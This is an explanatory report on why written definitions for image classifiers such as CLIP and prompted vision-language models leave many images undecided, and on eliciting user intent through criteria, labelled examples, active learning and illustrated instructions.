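# Natural-language specifications for vision models: why they are underspecified and how to elicit what the user means

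## What it means to tell a vision model in words what to look for

A natural-language specification for a vision model is text that tells the model which images to pick out. Someone sorting a large photo collection might write "flag images of healthy food", and the model accepts or rejects each image. Content moderators write specifications to catch images that break a platform's rules, and other people write them to search or curate images.

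For a long time, image classification relied much less on words. Developers fixed a list of categories, collected labelled photographs for each one, and trained a classifier to recognise only those categories. The best-known collection, ImageNet, supplied about 1.28 million training images for 1,000 categories, and adding a category meant labelling more images. A written specification saves that labour, but everything the labelled photographs used to convey has to come from the text or from what the model already associates with it.

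In this report, the user is the person whose judgement the model should reproduce. The concept is the kind of image the user wants the model to recognise, here healthy food. An image is in scope if it counts as an instance of the concept; otherwise it is out of scope.

### From a sentence to a classifier

One way to turn words into a classifier is to measure how well a text matches a picture. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, a pair of neural networks that they trained on 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet. The image encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding. The text encoder converts a text into a list of the same length. During training the two networks process a batch of 32,768 pairs at a time, and the training procedure adjusts them so that the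 embeddings of true pairs point in similar directions while those of mismatched pairs point apart. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

s(I, t) = f(I) · g(t) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

Here f(I) is the embedding of image I and g(t) is the embedding of text t.

Classification then needs no further training. A developer embeds a short text for each category, such as "A photo of a dog" or "A photo of a cat", and chooses the category whose embedding is closest to that of the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model works from a concept's name or description alone, without labelled examples. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet test images correctly, matching an earlier network trained on all 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

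When the user names only one concept, there are no other categories to compare it with. The simplest solution, which *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) used as a baseline, is to score each image by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the concept's text embedding. Someone still has to choose the score above which an image counts as a match, because a phrase like "healthy food" doesn't specify one.

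Small changes in wording can affect a model's accuracy. Radford and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points by using "A photo of a {label}" instead of the label alone. They also found that some labels were ambiguous. ImageNet uses "crane" for both a bird and a construction machine, and a dataset of pets includes "boxer", which the text encoder could just as easily match to an athlete as to a dog. Adding "a type of pet" to the prompt helped.

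Embedding matching handles exclusions poorly, and exclusions make up much of what a person means by healthy food. A search for "a kitchen with no toaster" tends to favour kitchens with toasters. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) measured how often CLIP picks the right caption for a picture. It succeeded 69.1% of the time when the right caption named what was present, but only 6.8% of the time when the right caption only said that an object was absent, where random guessing would score 25%. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the training data. People rarely caption a photograph with what is missing from it, so a model can do well in training by matching the nouns and ignoring the "no". The same paper distinguished negated captions from ordinary ones with at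 least 99% accuracy using CLIP's intermediate layers, so the text encoder does represent the negation, but the final similarity score makes poor use of it. The text encoder also takes at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), too few for a definition with several clauses.

The other way is to prompt a generative vision-language model, which takes an image and a text and writes an answer, so the text can be a full definition. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) builds its classifiers this way on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of its sample definitions of healthy food includes prepared dishes made mostly of healthy ingredients, such as salads, grain bowls or grilled fish with vegetables, and healthy drinks such as smoothies. It excludes processed food (pizza, mayonnaise, whipped cream), raw ingredients and farm scenes, and pictures in which food is not the main subject,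 such as people shopping for groceries. Each of these conditions is a criterion, something a person or a model can check against a picture. An image is in scope if it meets at least one inclusion and no exclusions.

The prompt wraps this definition in a procedure. It instructs the model to write out the requirements, check the image against each, combine the answers, and rate the image from 1 (fully out of scope) to 5 (fully in scope). The software then cuts the scale at 3 to get a yes or a no. In the notation of Wang and colleagues the definition d induces a classifier

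f_d(x) = P(y = 1 | x; d),

the probability that image x is in scope given the text d. A changed sentence in d yields a different classifier at once, with no retraining. The user does not write every part of the procedure, however. The prompt reserves a rating of 3 for images with weak evidence in favour and no strong evidence against, so the treatment of doubtful pictures depends on where a programmer placed the cut.

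Prompting handles exclusions better than embedding matching does, though the evidence is mixed. Sammani and colleagues rely on multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, to judge whether a retrieved picture really lacks the unwanted object. *NegVQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions that contain negation, found significant limitations in 20 vision-language models. Phrasing may explain part of the difference. Sammani and colleagues ask the judge whether the object is present and expect the answer "no", so the model doesn't have to interpret a negated sentence. A definition that lists its exclusions as separate conditions has the same advantage.

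Prompting has no clear lead at naming ordinary objects. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on corrected ImageNet labels. GPT-4o, from 2024, reached 82.4%, the best embedding model 87.1%, and the best classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels 90.0%. Newer prompted models may well do better, but the stronger reason to prompt is that a prompt can include a definition.

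### Intent, definition and behaviour

Suppose the model accepts a picture of a salad covered in mayonnaise, and the user objects. The user may always have been inclined to reject such a salad but written only "healthy food", with no criterion about dressings. In that case, the text needs a new criterion. If the text did exclude mayonnaise and the model accepted the picture anyway, the user needs a better model or a clearer prompt. Or the user may never have thought about dressings until this picture appeared, and needs to look at more salads before anyone can write a useful criterion.

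Separating intent, definition and behaviour helps to tell these cases apart. The intent is the set of judgements the user would make on images after reflection, whether or not anyone has written them down. The definition is the text given to the model to specify which images count. The behaviour is what the model actually accepts and rejects. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) makes a similar distinction for machine learning in general, between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective the designer builds into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does once deployed). The design specification in that account is usually a mathematical training objective. For a prompted vision model it is a paragraph of ordinary prose, which is far easier to edit but also easier to leave incomplete.

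Human-computer interaction researchers call these gaps "gulfs". In *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler*, Shankar and colleagues (2025) studied people who use language models to process large collections of documents. They describe a gulf of specification between the user and the prompt, where users have to discover what they want, often by exploring the data, and then express it. They also describe a gulf of generalization between the prompt and the data, where the instructions are clear but the model still fails on the actual documents. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses a broader term, the "gulf of envisioning", for the distance between what users intend and the prompts they end up with. The narrower terms are more useful for diagnosing a wrongly accepted salad because they show where the fix is needed.

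### Underspecification

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Its example is a travel assistant whose prompt sets the tone and the task but omits visa requirements. One version of the assistant reminds travellers about visas and another does not, and both comply with the prompt.

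For an image classifier, a behaviour is a complete set of yes-or-no judgements on the images it will be given. A definition is underspecified when several conflicting sets of judgements satisfy it. If a definition of healthy food leaves ten pictures undecided, and each could go either way independently of the others, then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of judgements fit the definition equally well, but the user wants one of them.

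Every text omits something, and a definition of healthy food needs no rule about the colour of the plate. A missing detail is "essential" when its absence changes judgements the user cares about, on images the model will actually be given. The same definition could be complete enough for a restaurant's own menu photographs but badly underspecified for pictures from the whole web.

A model can also meet an unstated requirement. In experiments on text tasks, Yang and colleagues found that language models almost perfectly met requirements missing from the prompt in 41.1% of cases. This success is fragile, because underspecified prompts were about twice as likely to perform worse after a change of model or prompt. By the same reasoning, a vision model that rejects the mayonnaise salad today might accept it after an update, even if nobody has changed the definition.

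The names of plain objects can be as ambiguous as a word like "healthy", which involves a value judgement. In the user study by Stretcu and colleagues, one participant received the concept "stop sign" with a brief description and had to decide the rest. The participant counted only real signs in traffic and rejected drawings, stickers and posters, with a self-driving car in mind, which should not brake for a stop sign on an advertisement. A shop that sells road-sign stickers would want nearly the opposite. Both users know what a stop sign looks like, but a model that finds every red octagon would still fail one of them, and nobody could tell which one from the words "stop sign" alone.

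Rudner and Toner call a similar task, picking out the CAPTCHA tiles that contain a traffic light, relatively straightforward to describe precisely. That is fair for a CAPTCHA, whose tiles usually come from street photographs, but much of the ease would disappear if the pictures also included cartoons, toys and shop displays. The annotators who relabelled ImageNet for Kisel and colleagues used a group chat to keep refining the definitions of even its everyday categories. People's questions about pictures are similarly incomplete, and in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) raised models' scores by 8 to 22 points just by adding the missing information to the question.

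### Scoring the match

To find out how close a model's behaviour comes to the intent, the user labels a set of images by hand and compares these labels with the model's answers. Three numbers summarise the comparison. Precision is the share of accepted images that are right. Recall is the share of right images that the model accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

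In an invented example, a user accepts 60 of 200 food pictures. With a vague definition, the model accepts 150 pictures, including 58 that the user accepted. With a revised definition, it accepts 80, including 50 that the user accepted. Two trivial classifiers, one that accepts everything and one that accepts nothing, serve as baselines.

| | Accepted | Right | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
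|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every image | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Vague definition | 150 | 58 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Revised definition | 80 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Reject every image | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

With the vague definition, the model finds nearly everything the user wants, but its F1 is not far above that of a model that accepts every picture. The revision removes 62 wrong images and 8 right ones. The ordinary average of precision and recall is similar for the two definitions, at 0.68 and 0.73. F1 is the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two values, so it stays low when precision is poor, even if recall is high.

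The last column gives accuracy, the share of all 200 judgements that are correct. Accuracy is misleading here because most of the pictures are out of scope, so a classifier that rejects everything scores 0.70, well above the vague definition. Wang and colleagues report F1 instead because their participants' personal definitions produced similarly lopsided labels.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a moderator who must not miss a dangerous image might reasonably prefer the vague definition. F1 also doesn't show why the model made a mistake. The 30 images it still gets wrong after the revision may reflect a missing criterion or one that the model failed to apply. Finally, the labels only approximate the user's intent, and they are only as good as the user's thinking on the day of labelling.

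### The working loop

Closing these gaps is an iterative process. The user chooses a form for the specification, such as written rules or labelled examples, and breaks the broad idea into criteria that a model can check. The next step is to find borderline images, which the current definition does not clearly settle. The user decides these cases, revises the definition, and tests it on new images, returning to an earlier step if the errors require it. Elicitation is any procedure that draws out the user's intent during this process, through questions, examples or feedback. Agile Deliberation, which Wang and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, combines most of these steps in one system. It fixes the form in advance as a structured text of inclusions and exclusions. The system proposes candidates for both, retrieves borderline images for the user to label, and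 has a language model draft several revisions of the definition. It keeps the draft with the highest F1 on the labels so far, which the user can edit before the next round.

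## Why a written definition leaves many images undecided

A written definition can leave an image undecided because the wording omits something or uses a word with no sharp boundary, because the user hasn't decided what they want, or because the image shows a situation nobody foresaw. The model usually answers anyway, filling the gap with a default from its training. Telling these causes apart helps because each needs a different remedy.

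### What speakers leave out

People rarely say everything they mean, because listeners can work out the rest. Pezzelle (2023), in *Dealing with Semantic Underspecification in Multimodal NLP*, explains that putting every detail into words takes a speaker more effort than inferring the details takes a listener. Someone who says "They put the flowers there" names neither the people nor the place, but anyone in the room who can see a vase of tulips on the windowsill understands, and a fuller sentence would give them no new information.

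Someone who writes "healthy food" as a definition for a vision model may be picturing a plate on a table, and it wouldn't occur to them to add that a field of cabbages doesn't count. A colleague who knew what the pictures were for would guess that. The model gets the words without the purpose and applies them to thousands of images the user has never seen. Stating the purpose, such as "for the front page of a recipe site", gives the model some of what the colleague would know.

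Models have also struggled to draw such inferences when the picture contains the answer. *FOCUS* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025) paired 2,000 ambiguous sentences with generated images that show which meaning is intended. In one example, a girl attaches a sticker to a notebook and the text adds "It is yellow", so only the picture shows which object is yellow. The best of six vision-language models gave correct and consistent answers less than 60% of the time. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The sentences also test grammatical ambiguities, such as what "it" refers to, which matter less in a definition than a missing criterion does.

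### Words without a sharp edge

A user can repair an omission by supplying the missing information, but vagueness is harder to remove. Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme (2021) explain why in *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness*, using an old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap, but removing enough grains leaves only one, and no particular grain marks the point where the sand stops being a heap. Knowing the exact number of grains doesn't help. The same problem arises if someone adds mayonnaise to a salad a teaspoon at a time and asks when it stops being healthy.

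Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied how people apply six such words to pictures: sunny, cloudy, new, old, adult and young. They took questions like "Is the sky cloudy?" from two existing collections of questions about photographs, and ten people rated each picture on a slider from "no" (0) to "yes" (100). When the researchers sorted the pictures by average rating, the ratings formed an S-shaped curve, with clear cases at both ends and a gradual rise between them.

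About half the examples were borderline. In one collection, 49% had at least one dissenter among ten yes-or-no answers, and in the other, 47% had an average slider rating between 15 and 85. Both thresholds are generous, since a single dissenter may have misclicked. The researchers also chose the words for their vagueness, so the figures show that borderline cases can be common but don't estimate how many a typical definition would produce.

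People's slider ratings stayed fairly close together even in the middle of the range. They largely agreed that a certain sky was somewhat cloudy, which they couldn't have recorded by answering yes or no. They agreed partly because the researchers dropped annotators whose ratings were too often on the opposite side of the scale from the majority. The model they tested, LXMERT from 2019, was trained on yes-or-no labels and put nearly all its answers at the extremes. Its accuracy on "sunny" questions in one collection fell from 99.67% for clear cases to 69.78% for borderline ones.

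LXMERT is obsolete, but yes-or-no decisions are still difficult. A model that rates images from 1 to 5, like the classifier Wang and colleagues built, can record that a sky is somewhat cloudy. A filter still has to accept or reject the picture, and the word "cloudy" doesn't set a cutoff. Some philosophers hold that an exact cutoff exists but nobody can know where it is, some that truth comes in degrees, and others that the cutoff shifts with the speaker's purposes. The last view is the most useful for writing a definition, because the user can state a purpose. A solar-panel installer and a wedding photographer could reasonably choose different cutoffs.

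### When skilled annotators disagree

Ordinary nouns cause disagreement too. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that takes a short noun phrase and outlines every matching object in a picture. The phrase can name anything a person can point to in an image, which makes the task inherently ambiguous. A "mouse" may be an animal or a computer device, "cozy" is a matter of taste, and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame.

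For one part of the benchmark, three annotators independently outlined the objects matching each phrase in an image, without seeing the model's output. They disagreed about exact borders, about how many separate objects an image contained (as with broccoli), and sometimes about whether the object was there at all. For example, they disagreed about whether the phrase "Jeep" applied to one photograph, possibly because many people use the brand name for any similar off-road vehicle.

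Carion and colleagues measured the disagreement by scoring one annotator's work against another's, as if one of them were the model. The score multiplies agreement on whether the object is present (1 is perfect) by agreement on the outlines (100 is perfect). They calculated it for the two annotators who matched best on each item and again for two chosen at random.

| Annotators compared | Presence | Outlines | Combined score |
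|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching pair | 0.99 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| Random pair | 0.87 | 63.4 | 55.5 |

Choosing the best of three pairs would raise the score even if every difference came from carelessness, so the gap of about 21 points doesn't measure ambiguity alone. The random pair better shows how much two skilled people agree when they read the same phrase. Its presence score of 0.87 is the closest counterpart to a yes-or-no judgement about an image. These figures cover only phrases with three annotations, which leaves out the benchmark's many deliberate near misses, such as "tabby cat" for a picture of a Siamese. On the other hand, annotators could reject phrases they found too vague, which probably removed some of the worst disagreements.

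Because several readings can be valid, the benchmark compares the model's output with all three annotations and keeps the best score. That is fair to a general-purpose model, but a user wants one particular reading. A model could match the best human score on this benchmark and still give that user the wrong Jeeps.

### When the user has not decided

Often a definition doesn't settle an image because the user has not yet decided how to classify it, rather than because they left out something they knew. Wang and colleagues found this when they analysed 20 definitions that professional content moderators had written in their regular work, along with the discussions around them. The moderators typically split a broad idea into parts, listed what to include and exclude, and revised the lists as difficult images turned up.

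One of these concepts was "beautiful images", with city parks and industrial factories as contrasting categories. The moderators then found an image of an industrial site that had been remodelled into a park. It fit both categories, so they reconsidered how to treat mixed or changing scenes in general. More careful writing would not have prevented the problem, because the team had not yet decided what the definition should say about such scenes.

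Asking the user about a particular image can help show why the definition leaves it undecided. If the user answers at once and can say why, the definition probably just omits a criterion. If they say "sort of", and learning more about the image doesn't change their answer, the word is vague and they need to choose a cutoff. If they hesitate, or want to know what else the rule would include, they probably haven't decided. The test is imperfect because people can make up a confident answer on the spot. Looking at a model's outputs can also change criteria that seemed settled, an effect called criteria drift.

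Wang and colleagues also held five one-hour sessions with professional moderators. In each session, the moderator used a template to define a new visual concept, searched for borderline images while thinking aloud, and then discussed the difficulties in an interview. The moderators usually found the concept easy to sketch, but to find truly borderline images they had to question their own intuitions and search slowly through a large dataset. Image-similarity search returned pictures that resembled one another without being borderline, and search queries from language models often didn't account for how messy the real images were.

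The study is small and qualitative, and the researchers chose the 20 definitions for their quality, so it can't show how often users are undecided. It does show that indecision isn't limited to beginners.

Their later user study suggests how much people can differ. Nine participants without professional moderation experience received the name "healthy food" and a short description. They spent about 45 minutes working out what it meant to them, some with the researchers' system and some by searching and editing by hand, and then labelled 200 test images. The researchers also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the short description alone. Its answers had an average F1 of 0.48 against the labels from people who had used the system and 0.82 against those from the manual group.

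The model and the description were the same for both groups, so the difference comes from the participants' labels. Precision was 0.33 and recall 0.99 for the group that used the system, so the model accepted about three images for every one these participants wanted. Precision was 0.73 and recall 0.92 for the manual group, or about five accepted images for every four wanted. The manual group must therefore have labeled roughly twice as many images as healthy food.

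The groups were tiny, and the tools may have influenced the labels. For example, people who had just looked at several borderline dishes might have become stricter. But whether the participants arrived with different views or developed them during the session, "healthy food" fitted both sets of judgements, and a model that satisfied one group would have disappointed the other.

### Images that nobody foresaw

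Even a user with settled views will find images that their definition doesn't decide, because a definition describes a kind of thing, while a photograph shows it from a particular viewpoint, in a particular setting and at a particular moment. In the study by Wang and colleagues, for example, participants came across dishes that were still being prepared. Someone may be sure that grilled chicken with peppers is healthy but have no rule for a raw chicken breast next to a chopped pepper.

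Other images are undecided because they don't show enough. The moderators reported that many borderline images were cropped, blurred, zoomed in, partly blocked by another object or full of background clutter. A close-up may show the lettuce in a bowl and cut off the bacon. Even a user who knows exactly which salads count needs a rule for such images. In video, later frames can sometimes resolve the doubt. Carion and colleagues describe a person entering a scene with only their hands visible, when nobody could tell whether the phrase "man" applies, and their system delays its output slightly to use later frames. A still photograph has no later frames, so the definition has to say whether to accept or reject in case of doubt.

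Depictions, like the drawings and stickers in the stop-sign example, are another undecided case. For food, these include a still life of a fruit bowl, a cartoon apple on a lunch box and the plastic sushi in a restaurant window. A person writing about nutrition is unlikely to think of any of these until they appear in the results.

Checking a random sample is a slow way to discover such gaps. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of examples N that a developer must inspect to discover a missing requirement with probability p_s:

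N = log(1 − p_s) / log(1 − p_relevant × p_violated × p_noticed)

p_relevant is the share of examples to which the requirement applies, p_violated is how often the model violates it on those examples, and p_noticed is the chance that the developer spots the error. The product of the three is the chance that an example reveals the gap. If a requirement applies to 20% of examples, the model violates it on half of those, and the developer always notices, then the developer needs to see about 29 examples to have a 95% chance of discovering the gap.

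The number of images a user must check rises quickly when the errors are in a rare kind of image. Suppose that drawings make up 2% of a photo collection and the model's labels differ from the user's on about half of them. The user would have to check about 300 random images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error, or about 600 if they overlook half of the errors while skimming. The formula assumes independent draws. If the drawings are clustered, a user who scrolls through the collection in order could easily miss them all. The calculation also covers only one missing criterion, and a new definition may lack many.

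### How the model fills the gap

Unless the developer allows an answer such as "unsure", a classifier has to accept or reject every image, including those the definition leaves open. Its decisions on those images then depend on its training. Carion and colleagues explain that when about half the annotators had read a phrase one way and half another, the way for their model to minimise training error was to output both readings with 50% confidence each. Users would have received conflicting and sometimes overlapping outlines.

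The researchers addressed this by training two alternative output components in parallel and, for each example, updating only the one with the smaller error. Each component came to specialise in one reading, and a separate classifier learned to predict which was more likely to be right. This reduced overlapping outlines by 15%. However, "right" here means closest to the annotators' labels, and a user who holds the less common reading gets no warning that the model has used the other one.

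A model can also keep its default reading of a sentence when the picture contradicts it. "Every kid climbed a tree" could mean one shared tree or a tree for each child, and people tend to assume the second. Zhou and colleagues found that several vision-language models showed a similar preference regardless of the picture. They tested only three sentences of this kind, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

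The most detailed measurements come from text. Yang and colleagues studied three tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They assembled 20 plausible requirements for each task by drawing on existing prompts, asking a language model to brainstorm, and analysing errors in sample outputs. Each prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements. They varied which ten so that every requirement was stated equally often, which let them compare how well a model met the same requirement with and without the instruction. Automated checkers judged the outputs and agreed with a human reviewer 95.6% of the time.

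The three models in the main comparison were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. When a prompt omitted a requirement, the models met it 22.6% less often on average, and 93.1% less often in the worst case. The 41.1% success rate mentioned earlier counts a missing requirement as correctly guessed only if the models met it at least 98% of the time.

The models guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Most criteria in an image definition also apply only in certain situations; a rule about dressings, for example, matters only when the image shows a dressing. The lower figure is therefore probably the better guide to how often a vision model would apply a user's rule without being told it.

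People also have trouble telling which requirements they need to write down. The models met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' existing prompts without being told them, so much of what developers had written was already the models' default behavior.

These defaults can change when a model is updated. Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, the models' accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements that prompts omitted, nearly twice the rate for stated requirements. Between two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for instance, product descriptions written from the same prompts became 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

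### Why writing more is not enough

Writing every requirement into the prompt can still leave some of them unmet. When Yang and colleagues gave models a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%.

Some requirements conflicted, such as making a code explanation accessible to beginners and describing how the code handles errors. About 11% of the pairs of requirements clearly conflicted, but performance also fell where the researchers saw no conflict. GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples once the prompt contained the full list. The researchers attribute such cases to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

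Adding a criterion can therefore make a definition more complete but the model less reliable on the existing criteria. In one test, Yang and colleagues improved accuracy by 3.8% and shortened prompts by 41% to 45% by using an algorithm to choose which requirements to state. The algorithm tended to drop requirements the model already met by default. A model update may change those defaults, so the researchers recommend continuing to test the omitted requirements.

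Newer models may handle far longer lists, and GPT-4o's performance already dropped less than the smaller Llama model's. Better instruction-following would make long definitions more practical, but it wouldn't settle whether the moderators' converted factory counts as beautiful or help a user add a rule for pictures they haven't thought of.

Much of the mechanism should also apply to images, because a prompted vision-language model reads its definition as text. Many criteria could plausibly compete in the same way. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns in two other text tasks, health advice and lesson planning. They also report that the results held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model Wang and colleagues use for their image classifier.

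The percentages may not carry over to images, because every task in the study produced text. Travel advice that misses one of 19 requirements is usually still useful, but a single misjudged exclusion can reverse the decision on an image. On the other hand, most criteria don't apply to a given picture, and a rule about fruit juice is unlikely to confuse a model looking at a salad. The classifier's prompt also tells the model to check each condition separately, which may reduce competition between them. Neither group measured the effect for images, which would require varying the number of criteria while keeping the pictures and the user's labels fixed. The experiment would also need to separate errors caused by overloaded prompts from the ordinary mistakes models make with a single clear rule.

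There is a little evidence on whether defaults differ between vision models. Wang and colleagues gave the short description of healthy food to two smaller Qwen3-VL models. Both reached an F1 of 0.47 against the labels of the participants who had used the system, almost the same as Gemini's 0.48. All three defaults were about equally far from what these people wanted, although models with the same F1 can still accept different images. The comparison also provides little evidence about updates, because it tested different models on one occasion rather than successive versions of the same model.

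## Choosing between written rules, labelled examples and illustrated instructions

A user who doesn't want the model's defaults can label example images, write rules, or write instructions with pictures. Labelling requires only yes-or-no judgements, but hundreds of them. Writing is quicker, but the user has to put into words what separates a yes from a no. Pictures can show what words leave vague, as long as the person or model reading the instructions uses the pictures.

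### Teaching by labels

The Agile Modeling system (Stretcu et al., 2023) relies mostly on labels, but the user begins with a few phrases. For the concept "healthy dish", a participant entered "salad", "fish dish", "vegetables" and "healthy food" as positive phrases, and "fast food", "fried food", "sugary food" and "fatty food" as negative ones. The system uses the negative phrases to find pictures that a classifier could easily confuse with the concept, and the user may still accept some of those pictures.

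The system embeds each phrase with CLIP or ALIGN (a similar pair of encoders) and retrieves the 100 nearest images for each phrase from a large unlabelled web collection. It picks 100 of the combined results at random and shows them one at a time, and the user marks each as in or out of scope. Participants took just under three minutes to mark a batch of 100.

The system then trains a small neural network on these labels to predict, from an image's embedding, the probability that the image is in scope. The large image encoder stays fixed, so there is little to train. The first network has one hidden layer of 16 units, and later ones have three layers of 128. Because 100 labelled images cover so little of the web, the system also adds 500,000 random images and labels them all as out of scope. Most of the concepts appeared in less than 0.1% of the collection, so for these, fewer than about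 500 of the automatic labels would be wrong.

In each later round, the system runs the classifier on 10 million unlabelled images and selects the next 100 by margin sampling. The margin of an image x is

m(x) = P(ŷ₁ | x) − P(ŷ₂ | x)

where ŷ₁ is the label that the classifier rates most probable and ŷ₂ is the runner-up. A small margin means that the classifier can hardly choose between them. With only two labels, and p as the probability that the image is in scope, the margin is |2p − 1|. An image with p = 0.95 has a margin of 0.90 and an image with p = 0.52 has a margin of 0.04, so the system would ask the user about the image with p = 0.52. Researchers call this general approach active learning, because the learning algorithm picks the examples that a person should label.

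The margin measures the classifier's uncertainty, which can differ from the user's. The margin may be small for a badly lit salad that the user would accept at a glance, and large for a dish that would make the user hesitate. Some later systems therefore search for borderline images by their meaning instead.

Fourteen volunteers each tried the system with a different concept. The initial batch and five more rounds took 24 minutes on average and produced 600 labels. Their classifiers then outperformed the zero-shot baseline by 16% in area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall across all cutoffs on a classifier's score. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of test images that are in scope.

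Labelling helped little in the first few minutes. A classifier trained on 100 labels was about as good as the zero-shot baseline, and with CLIP embeddings it was worse. After five minutes the classifier beat the baseline by at least 3%, and its lead grew more slowly after the third round of active learning. Labelling is therefore worth starting only if the user is willing to do several rounds. Replacing CLIP with ALIGN raised the average final score from 0.68 to 0.76 with the same amount of labelling.

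The baseline was also weak by current standards, because it used only the concept's name. The 16% gain therefore shows that 600 labels are better than a two-word name, but not that they are better than a full written definition in the prompt of a modern vision-language model.

The small network can only learn distinctions from labels if the fixed embedding already captures them. Toubal, Avinash and colleagues (2024) found in *Modeling Collaborator* that CLIP embeddings represent the general idea of a stop sign but don't easily separate real signs from pictures of signs, which is the distinction the stop-sign participant cared about. Labels are also hard to inspect or edit. A user who changes their mind about creamy dressings can add one line to a written definition, but with labels they have to find and relabel the affected salads.

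### Handing the labelling to other people

A user with little time might write down the concept and pay other people to label the images. Stretcu and colleagues tested this too. Each user wrote instructions for crowd workers, including the difficult cases they had met while labelling, and supplied positive and negative example images. Three workers labelled each image, and the majority vote set its label. The researchers ranked the 14 concepts by how well zero-shot CLIP did on them, and called the top seven easy and the bottom seven hard.

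Toubal and colleagues printed the resulting scores a year later. They are again areas under the precision-recall curve, measured against the user's own labels.

| Source of the labels | Seven hard concepts | Seven easy concepts | "Healthy dish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, about 600 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Crowd, about 600 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Crowd, about 3,000 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

On easy concepts such as pie charts, the crowd made up for its mistakes by labelling more images. On hard concepts, five times as many labels didn't help, and the average score fell slightly. A majority vote can correct one worker's mistake, but not an interpretation that most workers share and the user doesn't. More labels then only train the classifier more thoroughly on the crowd's concept. For "healthy dish", training on 3,000 crowd labels gave almost the same score as zero-shot CLIP got from the name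 alone, 0.46.

Results varied considerably by concept. With equal numbers of labels, the crowd did better than the user on "astronaut" and "hand pointing" and about equally well on "gourmet tuna". The user's average lead came mostly from "healthy dish" and "stop sign". Each concept had only one user, so a different volunteer could have changed the result. The evidence for the user's advantage is stronger in the comparison with the larger crowd, which did worse than the user on five of the seven hard concepts.

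Crowd labels can also help with a personal concept. Stretcu and colleagues added one round of 500 crowd labels to classifiers that users had trained with their own 600 labels, and average performance improved further. By then, the classifiers had already learned each user's interpretation of the concept from that user's labels.

### What makes instructions work for human readers

The crowd workers had written instructions and still missed the users' intent. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, ran the largest experiment on how to improve such instructions. They asked 864 annotators to outline the surgical instruments in 14,040 images from keyhole operations. The annotators included 156 workers from four professional labelling companies and 708 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

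Each annotator received one of three sets of instructions. The minimal version briefly described typical cases. The extended version added fuller definitions, counterexamples and some unusual cases. The illustrated version added pictures, including pictures of rare cases. The researchers counted an annotation as a severe error if it did not overlap the correct outline, for example because the annotator had missed the instrument.

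The extended text instructions brought no significant improvement over the minimal ones, although professional annotators had said in a survey that comprehensive text would help them. With the illustrated instructions, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with minimal text (95% range roughly 0.28 to 0.50). If 20% of annotations contained a severe error with minimal text, about 8.5% would with the illustrated instructions.

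The pictures mainly helped annotators recognise the instruments. Once they had found an instrument, annotators with pictures did not outline it significantly better than those without. The result is therefore more relevant to deciding whether something fits a concept than to outlining it. Most of the gains came from difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments.

The pictures may not explain all of the improvement, however. In a follow-up, *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the minimal text had 168 words, the extended text 446 and the illustrated version 961. The illustrated instructions therefore also had more than twice as much text as the extended ones, some of it in captions and labels for the pictures. Extending the minimal text had not helped, so the pictures probably account for most of the improvement, but the design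 can't separate their effect from that of the words explaining them.

The follow-up study also looked at companies whose experienced staff review and correct each annotation before delivery. These reviews barely changed the typical quality of the outlines, while illustrated instructions improved it substantially even without a review. The choice of annotators mattered even more. With the same instructions, a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker.

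Surgical instruments are a factual category, and everyone in these studies was aiming for the same correct outline. A user's idea of healthy food has no such outside standard. Pictures should also help there by showing which dishes the user counts as healthy, but the crowd workers for "healthy dish" had example images and still fell well short. A few examples may be enough to show what a rare instrument looks like but not to convey someone's taste.

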